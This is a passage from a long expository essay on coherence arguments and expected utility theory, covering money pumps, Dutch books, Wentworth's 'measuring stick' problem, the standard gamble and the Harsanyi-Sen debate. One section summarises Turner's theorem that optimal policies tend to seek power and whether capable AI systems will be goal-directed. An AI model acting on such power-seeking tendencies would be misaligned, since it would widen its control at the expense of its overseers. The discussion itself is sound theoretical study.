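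From 23, these options lead to 25, 22, 23 (because 23 isn't a multiple of 5) and 70. The stored value of 23 on turn 5 should therefore equal the highest of the values stored for these four numbers on turn 6. This is a *Bellman equation*, and it must hold whatever the final numbers are worth. We can check it by looking at five entries, without knowing the player's goal.

The post says that a system whose stored values break these equations doesn't maximise any utility function over the final numbers. This goes slightly too far, because if we double every value stored for turn 6, the values no longer match those for turn 5, but the player still makes the same choices. The post next tests the choices themselves, which is safer. Suppose an agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If it can choose freely between options of equal value, it must assign all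 three the same value. If it must choose at random between tied options, no values fit its choices.

### Why earlier rewards and histories have to be excluded

The toy theorem fails if the agent can also earn rewards along the way. Suppose A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2 at the end, but the agent gets a reward of 3 every time it stays put. Moving even once would give up at least 3 in rewards and gain at most 2, so staying put is the best policy even for an agent that cares how things end. As in Shah's construction, we can justify any other policy by making the reward for following it large enough. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence places real constraints only on agents whose choices mainly serve distant goals.

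Shah's construction can also work when utility depends only on the final state, if that state records the agent's history. Suppose the agent's world contains a diary that records every move. "A, having never moved" and "A, having gone to B and come back" are then different final states. If we give a value of 1 to every final state whose diary contains no moves and 0 to the rest, staying put is optimal from every starting point. Because of the diary, no two paths lead to the same state, so the agent never faces the same pair of next states from two different places, and its choices can't contradict each other. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* similarly points out that every policy is coherent in worlds where the agent can never return to a state and there is only one path between any two states.

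So it isn't enough to specify that utility depends on the final state. We also have to describe states coarsely enough to ignore how the agent got there, because the real world is full of records of that, such as memories, receipts and tyre marks. Leaving these out requires a judgment about what the agent could plausibly care about. Gustafsson has to make a similar judgment, though his is about what would be rational.

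### Why the proof needs a known state

The proof also fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and the agent can only stay or switch. It values A at 1 and B at 0, but can't tell them apart. It thinks there is a 70% chance that it is in A, so it stays, since switching would give it only a 30% chance of ending in A.

An observer who can see the state will find that the agent stays in whichever of A or B it is in. By the reasoning in the proof, A and B must then be equally valuable. But the agent prefers A, and its policy is the best available to it. It is a mistake to treat the agent as choosing between A and B, because it can choose only between gambles whose odds depend on its beliefs.

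The value of an action depends on everything the agent has observed, so we can't assign a value to each earlier state and assume the agent moves towards the highest. The agent might choose an action partly to gain information, or to record information in its environment for later use. Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty of this kind "completely destroys the proof", and that a fuller theorem should also derive the agent's probabilities. This is a serious limit because most coherence arguments are about choice under uncertainty.

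### Is staying put a dominated strategy?

The policy of staying put doesn't waste anything. An agent that is indifferent between A, B and C can follow it without loss, and so can an agent with preferential gaps between all three. The theorem leaves out the agent with gaps because it gives every final state a number, which assumes completeness. It also doesn't distinguish staying put from going round in circles. An agent that always moves from A to B, B to C and C to A reaches a different final state from each starting point, so its policy too is optimal only if all the final states are equally good. If each move used fuel, we would want to say that the circling agent was wasting fuel and the one staying put wasn't.

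We can call staying put dominated only if the agent passed up something it wants and could have had. Suppose Nora can trade her egg for an album, and then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she keeps the egg, she misses out on the dollar, which we can call a waste only because we know she wants it. More generally, we need a resource like this to test whether an agent is coherent.

Even then, an agent can fail to maximise utility without following a dominated strategy. Suppose Nora can make only one of these trades and would refuse it whether she started with the egg or the album. Her refusals are optimal only if the egg is worth at least as much as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, which is impossible for any utility function that values the dollar. But if she starts with the egg, she can get only the album, and if she starts with the album, she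 can get the dollar only by giving the album up. She can't rank the album against the egg, with or without the dollar, so she hasn't passed up anything better. We would have to assume completeness to get from the theorem to a dominated strategy here.

### Whether capable AI systems will look goal-directed

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tries to defend the link between utility and goals. On his view, a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts Shah's robot well. A program that models the whole world and then looks up which twitch has the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. But asking what move we would make if we wanted to win does help us predict a chess program.

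This explains what is wrong with the invented utility functions, which must contain the whole pattern of behaviour they are supposed to explain. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* similarly observes that expected utility theory doesn't seem to predict anything unless we combine it with some measure of complexity. But Shah replies to Fernandez that many people's best model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world.

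Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comments on her post, Grace distinguishes weakly having goals, which means being drawn towards some outcomes at least sometimes, from pursuing them consistently and effectively. Shah accepts that coherence arguments may explain how a system gets from weakly having goals to pursuing them consistently and effectively, though neither of them knows how strong the effect is. He objects to the claim that a system must have goals at all because it is intelligent. He thinks a superintelligent expert system, for example, might not care about anything.

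Anyone who predicts that capable AI systems will be goal-directed therefore needs a separate reason to expect them to care about outcomes. Training could provide one. If developers reward a system for the results of long tasks, they will tend to select against policies that go round in circles, even if someone could invent a utility function that those policies maximise. That argument is reasonable, but it is about how people build AI systems, and it doesn't imply that such a system would care only about results. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour along the way. If Bob turns down a profitable fraud, he may end the year poorer than he could have been, and someone who looked only at his bank balance would think he had made a mistake.

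## Money as a measuring stick for utility, and the search for an equivalent

Bob's bank balance doesn't measure his honour, but he does want more money. Without some quantity he wants more of, we couldn't say he had wasted anything. Most of the arguments so far have judged agents by what they pay: the job candidate paid the dean, Ruth paid for a lock, and Nora paid to keep an egg she already owned. Wentworth calls a resource that can be used this way a *measuring stick of utility*. He thinks every coherence theorem needs one, and that the hard part is recognising one when we don't already know what counts as a resource.

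### What money does in the argument

Money is useful as a measuring stick because the agent wants more of it, other things equal, and because amounts add across decisions. Someone who pays $1 for one thing and $1 for another has spent $2. Wentworth compares money to a ruler, where lengths along a straight line add and a bigger number means a greater distance.

In his example, someone with a pepperoni pizza pays $1 to upgrade to mushroom, another $1 to upgrade to anchovy, and another $1 to upgrade to pepperoni. Suppose they began with $10. If a utility function over toppings and money explains these purchases, it must satisfy

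u(pepperoni, $7) > u(anchovy, $8) > u(mushroom, $9) > u(pepperoni, $10).

So the same pizza is better with $7 than with $10. If more money is always better given the same topping, no such utility function exists. To keep the utility function, we would have to say that this person sometimes prefers less money, perhaps because they dislike carrying coins. They could have a utility function over something else, such as their history of upgrades, but that wouldn't be a utility function over toppings.

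This is Wentworth's answer to the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We choose the measuring stick and the things to be measured in advance, and then ask whether any utility function over those things fits what the agent spends. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* similarly restricts utility functions to final states.

A commenter asked why the argument needs a resource, since anyone can see that the preferences go in a circle. The prices in Wentworth's post provide a good answer. If the swaps are free, the person may like all three toppings equally, but paying for each swap rules that out. The commenter fell back on the point that a utility function requires transitivity anyway, which is true but gives the agent no reason to want a utility function.

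The person in the example only pays, so we would know they had lost something without adding up the payments, even if they paid for each upgrade in a different currency. Addition matters when some trades bring money in. Someone who pays $3 in one trade and gets $2 in another is $1 worse off, but only because the dollars are interchangeable. We couldn't add up Alice's January and July fruit this way if it rotted in between.

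### The measuring sticks used so far

The arguments in earlier sections rely on different resources, and some ask much more of them than others do.

| Argument | Measuring stick | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Money pumps | A small cost that the agent would accept to get what it prefers | A full circle of trades may cost nothing |
| Exchange rates | Amounts of goods that go into one total | Trading at different rates may waste nothing |
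| Dutch books | Stakes whose utility is proportional to their size, at the same rate in every state | Betting prices may not be probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | A scale of payoffs in each state that the agent will average | An undominated choice may not fit any prior |

The table leaves out the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage because they start from axioms about preferences and don't need a resource.

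Money pump arguments require the least from a measuring stick. The Upfront Money Pump involves a single payment, so there are no payments to add up, and Gustafsson allows the payment to be in a different good for each preference. The argument therefore requires less than Wentworth's two properties, although a common resource makes it much easier to see how much an agent has wasted.

Dutch book arguments must assume far more. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, a philosopher's blog post, states the usual assumptions, that the bettor is risk-neutral and that their utility is linear in some quantity. The post grants both for the sake of argument but calls them unrealistic.

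For betting prices to match a person's probabilities, an extra dollar must be worth the same to him in every state, as well as having a steady value within each one. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1/4 chance of drought, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to him in a drought as in a normal year. He will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a drought. At that price, he gains 50 cents in a drought and loses 50 cents in a normal year. The gain is worth three times as much to him as the loss but is a third as likely, so the two balance. By the same reasoning, he will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on a normal year. His prices add up to $1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him, but an observer who took them for probabilities would think he expected a drought half the time.

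One way to avoid the problem is to begin with utilities instead of money. The blog post's example can be adapted to a race between three horses. Someone has a degree of belief of 0.7 that the first horse will win and 0 that one of the other two will. Their degree of belief is 0.8 that one of the first two will win and 0 that the third will. Option A has a utility of 78 if the first horse wins and 77 otherwise. Option B has a utility of 74 if one of the first two wins and 75 otherwise. A is better whoever wins, but its expected utility is 0.7 × 78 = 54.6, which is lower than B's 0.8 × 74 = 59.2.

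The post proves that an agent choosing by expected utility always values a dominating option above the one it dominates if and only if its degrees of belief are ordinary probabilities multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. The constant can be less than 1 because it scales every option's expected utility by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The person whose probabilities added up to 0.9 turned down a sure gain only because they didn't apply those probabilities to the apple they already had. If they had done so, they would have valued the apple at 0.9 and accepted the offer.

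This argument works without money, but it relies on the numbers 78 and 74. If the agent already has a utility for every outcome, we don't need a measuring stick to work those utilities out.

### Does a dollar have to be worth the same each time?

One reader of Wentworth's post described a measuring stick as a resource that the agent can trade "in equal proportions to utility". Another objected that few human goods would qualify, because an extra dollar usually means less to people who already have a lot of money.

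Suppose Sam's utility is the natural logarithm of his wealth in dollars, plus an amount that depends on his pizza topping. If he has $100 and a better topping would add 0.01 to his utility, the upgrade is worth about $1 to him, since ln(100) − ln(99) is about 0.01. If he has $10,000, the same upgrade is worth about $100. He likes the topping just as much in both cases, but he misses each dollar less when he is rich.

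At any given level of wealth, Sam will pay more for an upgrade he likes more, so his prices still rank the toppings correctly. But the ratios between his prices don't match the ratios between the utilities. With $100, he would pay up to about $63 for an upgrade that added 1 to his utility. That upgrade is worth a hundred times as much to him as the first one, but he would pay only about 63 times the price. We can correct for this if we know how he values money. If the most he would pay is p when his wealth is w, the upgrade adds −ln(1 − p/w) to his utility.

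The ranking can also fail if we compare prices he would pay at different levels of wealth. Suppose the most Sam would pay for mushroom was $1 when he had $100, and the most he would pay for anchovy was $50 when he had $10,000. The larger sum reflects the weaker preference, because the mushroom upgrade added about 0.01 to his utility and the anchovy upgrade only about 0.005.

So a measuring stick doesn't have to be linear to reveal a circle of preferences, because the chain of inequalities above only requires more money to be better. But to measure how *much* the agent prefers one thing to another, we need a stick that is linear or that we can correct. Small stakes help, because a dollar is worth almost the same to Sam whether he has $10,000 or $9,999.

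We can learn the correction from gambles. Sam is indifferent between keeping $100 and flipping a coin for either $50 or $200, as we would expect if his utility is logarithmic. This inference relies on the expected-utility formula. Rewarding people with chances of winning a fixed prize is a neater solution, but it relies on the formula too. A 30% chance is worth three times as much as a 10% chance to an expected-utility maximiser, but not to Ruth, who doesn't weigh chances in proportion to their size. So we can be sure the measuring stick is linear only for agents that already satisfy the independence axiom.

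Another commenter proposed a condition that was too weak, requiring only that more of the resource is never *worse*. An agent could then stop caring about the resource once it had enough. Someone so rich that $3 makes no difference to them could keep paying for pizza upgrades that lead back to the pizza they started with, without wasting anything they want.

The same commenter asked which resource is the measuring stick if there are several. If the agent can freely exchange them, any of them can serve as one, just as Alice could value her fruit in apples or in plums. The commenter therefore added the condition that the agent can trade the resource for other things it cares about.

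### Finding resources in an unfamiliar world

We already know that money is a resource among people. Wentworth thinks we can also sensibly use money or energy to judge many other systems, because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. A system that throws these means away probably can't steer much of the world towards any goal. But he calls this argument intuitive and qualitative, and asks what would make it precise.

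He poses the problem with a thought experiment in which someone hands you a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics. What program could you run on it to identify all the resources? And what could you learn from the answer about the utility functions those resources can measure? He wants to derive the answer from the physics, without assuming at the start that some part of the simulation is an agent.

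This condition makes the problem difficult. We normally call something a resource because somebody can use it to get what they want, so if we also need resources to find out who wants what, our reasoning is circular. Sugar is a resource for a bacterium, but we know this partly because we already think of the bacterium as an organism that feeds. If we had only a grid of cells changing colour according to some rule, we would have to identify the sugar and the bacterium at the same time.

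One reader suggested looking for agents directly, using a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the program could prove something about the simulated world only by assuming that it would cooperate, that world might contain agents that reason like the program. Wentworth objected that low-level physics has no place for concepts such as cooperation. The reader replied that these concepts belonged to the search program and didn't have to appear in the world's physics. This answers the objection, but the method would at best find agents that reason like the program, so it seems unlikely to find a bacterium.

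Solving the measuring-stick problem would give us a physical test for whether a system contains an agent. Wentworth also hopes that it would let us measure how effectively a system can steer the world, and that systems that waste fewer resources could steer it more precisely.

### Energy and time

Energy is an obvious candidate, since amounts of it can be added and almost everything people do requires some. *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* argues that abstract models of agents focus too much on information and leave out energy. Its example is modeling a set of wooden cubes from video. Most of the information in the video may be about scratches and lighting. But a scratch displaces very little mass compared with the whole cube, and the light carries little energy, so a model based on energy would mainly describe how the cubes move. This suggests that energy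 can identify what matters physically, but we would still need a reason to think it can identify what matters to an agent.

A commenter objected that we don't care about most energy. The oceans, for example, contain an enormous amount of heat, but almost none of it can do useful work. We care about *free* energy, the part that can. Whether energy is free depends on its surroundings, so we can't measure free energy by looking at one object alone.

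An unfamiliar world might also have no energy. According to the post, the simple models AI researchers use for sequences of decisions don't guarantee that energy is conserved. In real physics, conservation follows from the laws staying the same over time, together with further assumptions about the form of those laws. A simulation can work perfectly well without those assumptions.

Even where free energy is available, more of it isn't always better. An explosion in your kitchen, for example, releases a lot of it but does you harm. Fires also consume free energy without wanting it, so a search for places that consume a lot of it will find a burning forest before a bacterium.

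Time is more widely available, since any world in which things happen has some version of it. Agents can also waste it, as the passenger who took taxis between three cities did. Turner, the AI researcher whose work on power comes next, notes that money would be useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri, but time to live would not. However, time passes at the same rate for a rock and for a person. An agent's use of an hour tells us something only if we know what else it could have done, and the value of those alternatives depends on its goals.

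### The range of outcomes within reach

Money, energy and time all let an agent choose from more outcomes. We could try to measure the range of available outcomes directly, and treat whatever widens it as a resource.

Turner and his co-authors propose such a measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a goal R assigns a reward to each state, let V*(s) be the highest total the agent can get from state s. Averaging V*(s) over many possible goals tells us how useful it is to be in s when we don't know what the agent wants. Power is an adjusted version of this average:

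Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V*(s) − R(s).

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into a typical reward per step.

Suppose one corridor leads to three rooms and another leads to only one, and an agent that enters a room stays there. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the single room is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of the three is worth 3/4. These averages are the corridors' powers. The paper proves more generally that keeping options open tends to increase power and tends to be the best policy.

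A patient agent loses little power by making a mistake it can undo. If all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can always move between two states in a single step, the powers of those states differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. This fits our intuition that a detour is a serious waste only if it uses up something the agent can't get back.

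But power doesn't have both of the properties that made money useful, because the gains from separate decisions don't simply add. A second room raises a corridor's power from 1/2 to 2/3, and a third raises it to 3/4, so the gain from opening a door depends on how many are already open.

The result also depends on which goals we average over, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out. If we count only goals that give the single room a reward of 1, its corridor has a power of 1, more than the corridor with three rooms. We could use a neutral set of goals, but which set looks neutral depends on how we divide the world into states. For example, painting a line down the middle of the single room might turn it into two states.

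Power also doesn't fully solve Wentworth's problem, because we can't calculate power without first knowing which part of the world is making the decisions and what actions it can take.

Turner has nevertheless found a connection between power and coherence. If preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they still satisfy them after the outcomes' labels are swapped. One room on the left and three on the right can be strictly ranked in 24 ways, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them. If we know only that an agent ranks the rooms coherently, and have no reason to favour one ranking over another, we should expect it to go right. But if the agent ranks complete histories of its actions and observations, this reasoning favours neither direction, because as many histories can begin with going left as with going right. As with Shah's twitching robot, we can use coherence to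 predict what an agent will do only if we limit what its preferences can be about.

### Counting bits of optimisation

If one decision leaves three outcomes open and an unrelated decision leaves four, there are twelve combinations. The numbers of outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add. This suggests measuring an agent's influence in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of possible outcomes.

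Wentworth gives the example of a marble that could be in any of 16 slots. If you tip the box so that the marble has to land in one of 4 of them, you have halved the possibilities twice and performed two bits of optimisation. In general, he uses a standard quantity from information theory to measure how far the probabilities of the outcomes with the optimiser at work are from a reference set of probabilities. He proves that if you control the far end of a chain of causes only through your outputs, you can't perform more bits of optimisation there than you did on the outputs.

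A reader tested this on an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, so a player can send 36 million bits in an hour. Any strange event the player brings about in that time must therefore have had at least a 1 in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of happening with random inputs.

Another reader pointed out that when a player walks away, the game receives no inputs rather than random ones. If the reference is a keyboard that nobody touches, pressing any key has probability zero under that reference, so the number of bits is infinite. Wentworth leaves the choice of reference open. Choosing one means deciding what the world would have been like without the optimiser, which requires knowing where the optimiser is.

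### Optimisation at a distance

Wentworth's own proposal starts with that difficulty. In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), he represents the world as a network of causes and tries to say which parts of it are agents. We could draw a boundary around anything, including a rock, and call whatever crosses it "actions", but then the rock would count as perfectly successful at doing whatever it does. A boundary around a person is also awkward, because molecules of hair and air constantly collide there and nobody would call that an action. Drivers may also think of the whole car as part of themselves.

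His solution is to consider only systems that steer things far away, where "far" means that many layers of causes separate the system from what it steers. When you plan a party, you act days before it happens, but a rock in the corner of a room doesn't change what the room will be like next week.

Wentworth relies on his Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. If information passes through many layers, whatever isn't almost perfectly preserved from one layer to the next eventually disappears. Distant things therefore affect each other only through what survives, which is usually a short summary. The collisions between hair and air leave almost no trace at a distance except in quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes counting only what gets into the summary as the agent's actions.

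One objection is that we can always translate a distant goal into a nearby one. If an agent wants a good party on Saturday, we can score each thing it does on Monday by how good a party it leads to on average. Wentworth agrees, but says that some goals about Monday's actions don't correspond to any goal about Saturday. He acknowledges that he hasn't yet proved that optimisation at a distance is a real restriction.

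Readers also raised difficult cases. A bacterium follows a chemical trail right next to it, but Wentworth answers that it is steering its own *future* state, which is far away in time. If a person presses buttons according to the state of a rock, the rock has distant effects too, and he says he didn't intend the post to settle where the agent's boundary lies in such a case. Asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to it, he replied that he probably wouldn't care about that agent. This is reasonable if we want to find systems that might affect us, but as a definition of an agent, it leaves out some things we would otherwise count.

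### Resources as what distant decisions share

In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth uses the same idea to look for resources. His example is a company whose employees make thousands of decisions without knowing much about one another's work. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know how station 13 on an assembly line in Shenzhen works, but if that station starts spending an extra 10 cents on each item, the cashier eventually has to charge about 10 cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops have 10,000 fewer to sell.

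So most of the information stays where it is, and the little that has to be shared is mainly totals, such as money spent and items made. Wentworth suggests that these totals *are* the resources. A coherence argument can then apply to each department separately. If the marketing department could run the same advertisements for less, it is wasting money the rest of the company could use.

The proposal is attractive because it lets us identify resources without starting from a list of useful things. We look for parts of the world that affect each other only through a few numbers, and in principle we can find those parts from the physics. The proposal also explains why resources differ from place to place. Dollars are a resource in our economy because they connect its shops and factories, which they wouldn't do in Alpha Centauri.

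Wentworth considers additivity the more mathematically demanding of a measuring stick's two properties. He says he has argued elsewhere that we can write the summaries as sums over local decisions, but a reader who summarised the post still counted this as an open problem. The reader also found it strange to identify resources with information that survives perfectly over long distances, since we usually think of a resource as something we use up. But when you spend a dollar, it still exists and only its owner changes.

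Wentworth replied that he shared most of these confusions. He thought resources should have to meet conditions beyond being well-preserved summaries, including conditions about additivity and about who controls or owns them. He added that he hadn't properly distinguished actions from observations in his posts, and that he didn't yet know exactly what the summaries should be preserved *over*.

The other property, that more is better, may cause just as much trouble. Suppose a hundred households share a river. Water looks like a resource because the total amount they take affects a farm downstream. The total amount of soap they pour into the river also affects the farm, and the households control that too, yet nobody on the farm wants more of it. We can learn from the physics that both totals affect the farm, but to know that more water helps and more soap harms, we need to know something about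 what the farmers are trying to do.

### Control, knowledge and goals that need no resources

Wentworth's mention of ownership matters because a resource is good for an agent only if the agent controls it. As one commenter put it, a resource in an enemy's hands makes you worse off. We therefore have to determine who owns the free energy in a region as well as how much there is, which requires a boundary between the owner and everyone else. Wentworth hoped that optimisation at a distance would provide that boundary.

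Rivalry also complicates the use of money to measure utility. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, as another commenter suggested, then a raise for everyone leaves nobody better off. Each person still wants more money, other things equal, so money can measure individual preferences, but we could no longer treat a larger total amount of money as an improvement.

Knowledge is harder to treat as this kind of resource. A commenter imagined someone with no money and no contacts who understands the world so well that any project they start is likely to succeed. They can use their understanding to raise funds, and the funds to get results. Their understanding seems to be a resource, but it doesn't behave like money. Two copies of the same manual don't contain twice as much knowledge as one, and you can teach someone without forgetting what you taught them. A good tool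 is a less extreme case. Another commenter noted that we use up dollars and fuel but can reuse a screwdriver. We can still say that an agent wasted the time it spent looking for a screwdriver, but using the screwdriver hardly shows what the agent prefers.

More options aren't always an advantage either, because an agent with limited ability to compare them may choose worse from a thousand than from ten. We could count the effort of comparing as a disadvantage, but we would then need to know how the agent thinks.

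Some goals require few resources. Someone who wants to sit quietly under a tree may have no use for more money, and neither does an agent that wants only to follow a particular sequence of movements. Wentworth argues that systems whose preferences can't be measured in resources are less important to study because they don't steer much of the world. This claim is about which agents matter, so it doesn't show that the others are incoherent.

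Whether a system can be exploited also depends on who is testing it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other would say it is agent-like "with respect to you", since a trader who knows more might easily exploit a market that you can't. A rock resists everybody's money pumps because it never pays for anything. To tell the rock from the market, we have to count the gains a system passes up as well as the losses it accepts, which requires an independent account of what counts as a gain for that system.

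### What a solution would have to deliver

A procedure that solved Wentworth's problem would take a description of some physics and return a list of quantities, without our telling it where the agents are. For each quantity, it would have to specify who can spend it, how amounts from different decisions combine, and a set of goals for which having more is better. That set can't include every possible goal, because the person under the tree would then be a counterexample, but it has to be broad enough that we could apply the results to an agent whose goals we didn't know.

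The procedure would then have to give the right answers in cases where we already know them. In an economy it should find money, and in a dish of bacteria it should find sugar or something close to it. It shouldn't identify the soap in the river or the heat in the ocean, at least not as things of which more is better. It should also distinguish a bacterium from a forest fire. Both consume fuel and spread, but a fire doesn't forgo fuel now to get around a trench later.

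## The unit, zero point and comparisons that coherence leaves undetermined

If we found a measuring stick, used it to learn all of an agent's preferences, and confirmed that they satisfied every axiom, we could write down a utility function for the agent. But we would have to choose its zero point and unit ourselves, because none of the agent's choices depends on either.

An agent that assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 8 to £1,000 and 10 to £2,000 prefers a sure £1,000 to a 75% chance of £2,000, because 8 is more than the gamble's expected utility of 7.5. If we double its utilities and add 5, they become 5, 21 and 25. The sure £1,000 now scores 21 and the gamble scores 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 5 = 20, so the agent chooses as before. In general, if v = au + b and a is positive, replacing u with v multiplies every lottery's expected utility by a and then adds b, so it can't change which lottery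 scores highest.

A change that preserves only the order of the utilities can change which option wins. If we square the original utilities, they become 0, 64 and 100, and the gamble wins with a score of 75.

It therefore means nothing to say that £1,000 has a utility of 8, or that £2,000 has 1.25 times the utility of £1,000. On the other scale, their utilities are 21 and 25, so the ratio is about 1.19. But on both scales, the step from nothing to £1,000 is four times as big as the step from £1,000 to £2,000. Similarly, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since these are 68°F and 50°F, but the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 25°C in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

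Only these ratios of differences mean anything, and we can read them off from gambles. The agent is indifferent between a sure £1,000 and a probability p of winning £2,000 when

p = (u(£1,000) − u(£0)) / (u(£2,000) − u(£0)) = 0.8.

### The standard gamble

We can also use the formula in reverse, as we did with the orange, the apple and the plum. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is then the probability *p* at which the agent finds that outcome exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. This procedure is called the *standard gamble*. Health economists use it to value states of health, usually with full health at 1 and death at 0.

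Suppose Priya has constant back pain, and a surgeon offers an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She would accept a risk of death below 10% and refuse a higher one, so if death has a utility of 0 and healthy life has a utility of 1, life with back pain has a utility of 0.9. If she would run at most a 3% risk to cure deafness in one ear, life with that deafness has a utility of 0.97. She should then be willing to exchange the pain for the deafness if the risk of dying is below about 7%, since 0.93 × 0.97 is about 0.9. If she isn't, she has broken one of the axioms.

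Suppose Priya considers some state of health worse than death, and is indifferent between death and a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of that state. If we keep death at 0, the state has a utility of −4. If we set the state to 0 instead, death rises to 0.8 and back pain to 0.98, although Priya minds her back pain just as much as before.

Someone who wouldn't accept *any* risk of death to cure back pain violates continuity, and no number between 0 and 1 describes their attitude to the pain.

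### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

Priya's surgeon told her the odds, but for most uncertain events we have to infer an agent's probabilities from its bets. This can go wrong, as it did with the farmer's drought tickets, when a dollar is worth more to the agent in one state than in another.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and the statistician Joseph Kadane used currencies to make the general point in 1990. Suppose an agent values a ticket that pays $1 in state 1 exactly as much as a ticket that pays $1 in state 2. A dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2. If a dollar is worth the same in both states, the agent must consider the states equally likely. But if a *yen* is worth the same in both states, a dollar is worth twice as much in state 2, so the agent can value the tickets equally only if it considers state 1 twice as likely as state 2.

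Both descriptions fit every bet the agent makes, just as doubling the payoffs for rain and halving rain's relative weight left every choice about the umbrella unchanged.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help us tell whether dollars or yen have constant value. Suppose it sees evidence that is three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. Its odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 if we assume dollars have constant value, and from 2:1 to 6:1 if we assume yen do. Either way, it now values the ticket on state 1 three times as much as the ticket on state 2. With constant yen, the ratio of values is 6 × 100 to 1 × 200, which is 3:1.

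Savage's theorem gives an agent unique probabilities only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. His postulates leave open whether it is getting a dollar or getting 100 yen that has constant utility across states. The economist Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation can't uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when tastes depend on the state.

In 1973, Peter Fishburn proposed using a wider range of preferences. We could ask the farmer, for example, whether he would rather have $100 in a drought or $50 in a normal year. With enough comparisons like this, we could put his utilities for both kinds of year on one scale. But he can't choose the weather, so we would have to rely on what he said instead of what he did.

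We can predict the farmer's bets with any description that fits them, but we need the right one to learn from his bets how likely a drought is.

### Does the number measure value or caution?

Priya's 0.9 could mean that life with back pain is 90% of the way from death to full health. It could also mean that such a life is only 81% of the way, but she is cautious and judges a gamble by averaging the *square roots* of how good its outcomes are. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so she would accept exactly the same operations in either case.

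*On The Independence Axiom* warns against confusing these two quantities. The theorem's utilities needn't measure how good anything would be, although "maximise expected utility" sounds like the attractive advice to average how good the outcomes would be. The warning is fair, but it assumes that there is a fact, independent of any gamble, about how much better one outcome is than another. The economists John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen disagreed about whether to accept this assumption.

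In the 1950s, Harsanyi gave two arguments for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. His Aggregation Theorem concerns a fixed group of people and makes three assumptions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall also satisfies the axioms.
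- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

So, with suitable units for each person's utility, one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has the higher sum of everyone's expected utilities.

To see where the sum comes from, suppose the group is Ann and Ben, and write W(1, 0) for the overall utility of an outcome that gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0. Compare a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with one between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both flips give each person an expected utility of 1/2, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall, and W(1, 0) + W(0, 1) = W(1, 1) + W(0, 0). If we set W(0, 0) to 0, benefiting both is worth as much as benefiting Ann alone plus benefiting Ben alone.

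Someone who values equality may already object that the two coin flips are not equally good, because one always leaves Ann and Ben unequal and the other never does.

Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem gives a similar sum, but starts from someone who thinks they are equally likely to be any member of a society and ranks societies on that basis.

### Sen's objection and Harsanyi's reply

Sen objected that Harsanyi had added up people's utilities rather than their well-being. Suppose everyone is as cautious as Priya, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 1 and Ben 0. Another gives them 0.36 each. The second policy has the higher total utility, 1.2 against 1, but the lower total well-being, 0.72 against 1. Choosing it, as Harsanyi's formula requires, gives extra weight to the worse off, which a utilitarian wouldn't do.

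Weymark's (1991) *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* formalized this criticism and made it better known. The expected-utility theorem guarantees that we can describe Priya by averaging the numbers 0, 0.9 and 1, but we can also describe her by averaging the square roots of 0, 0.81 and 1. The first description is simpler, but that doesn't make its numbers a measure of her well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who worked along utilitarian lines did little to answer it.

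Harsanyi answered, but he didn't see what Sen was asking for. He thought that if we always choose the policy that maximises a sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

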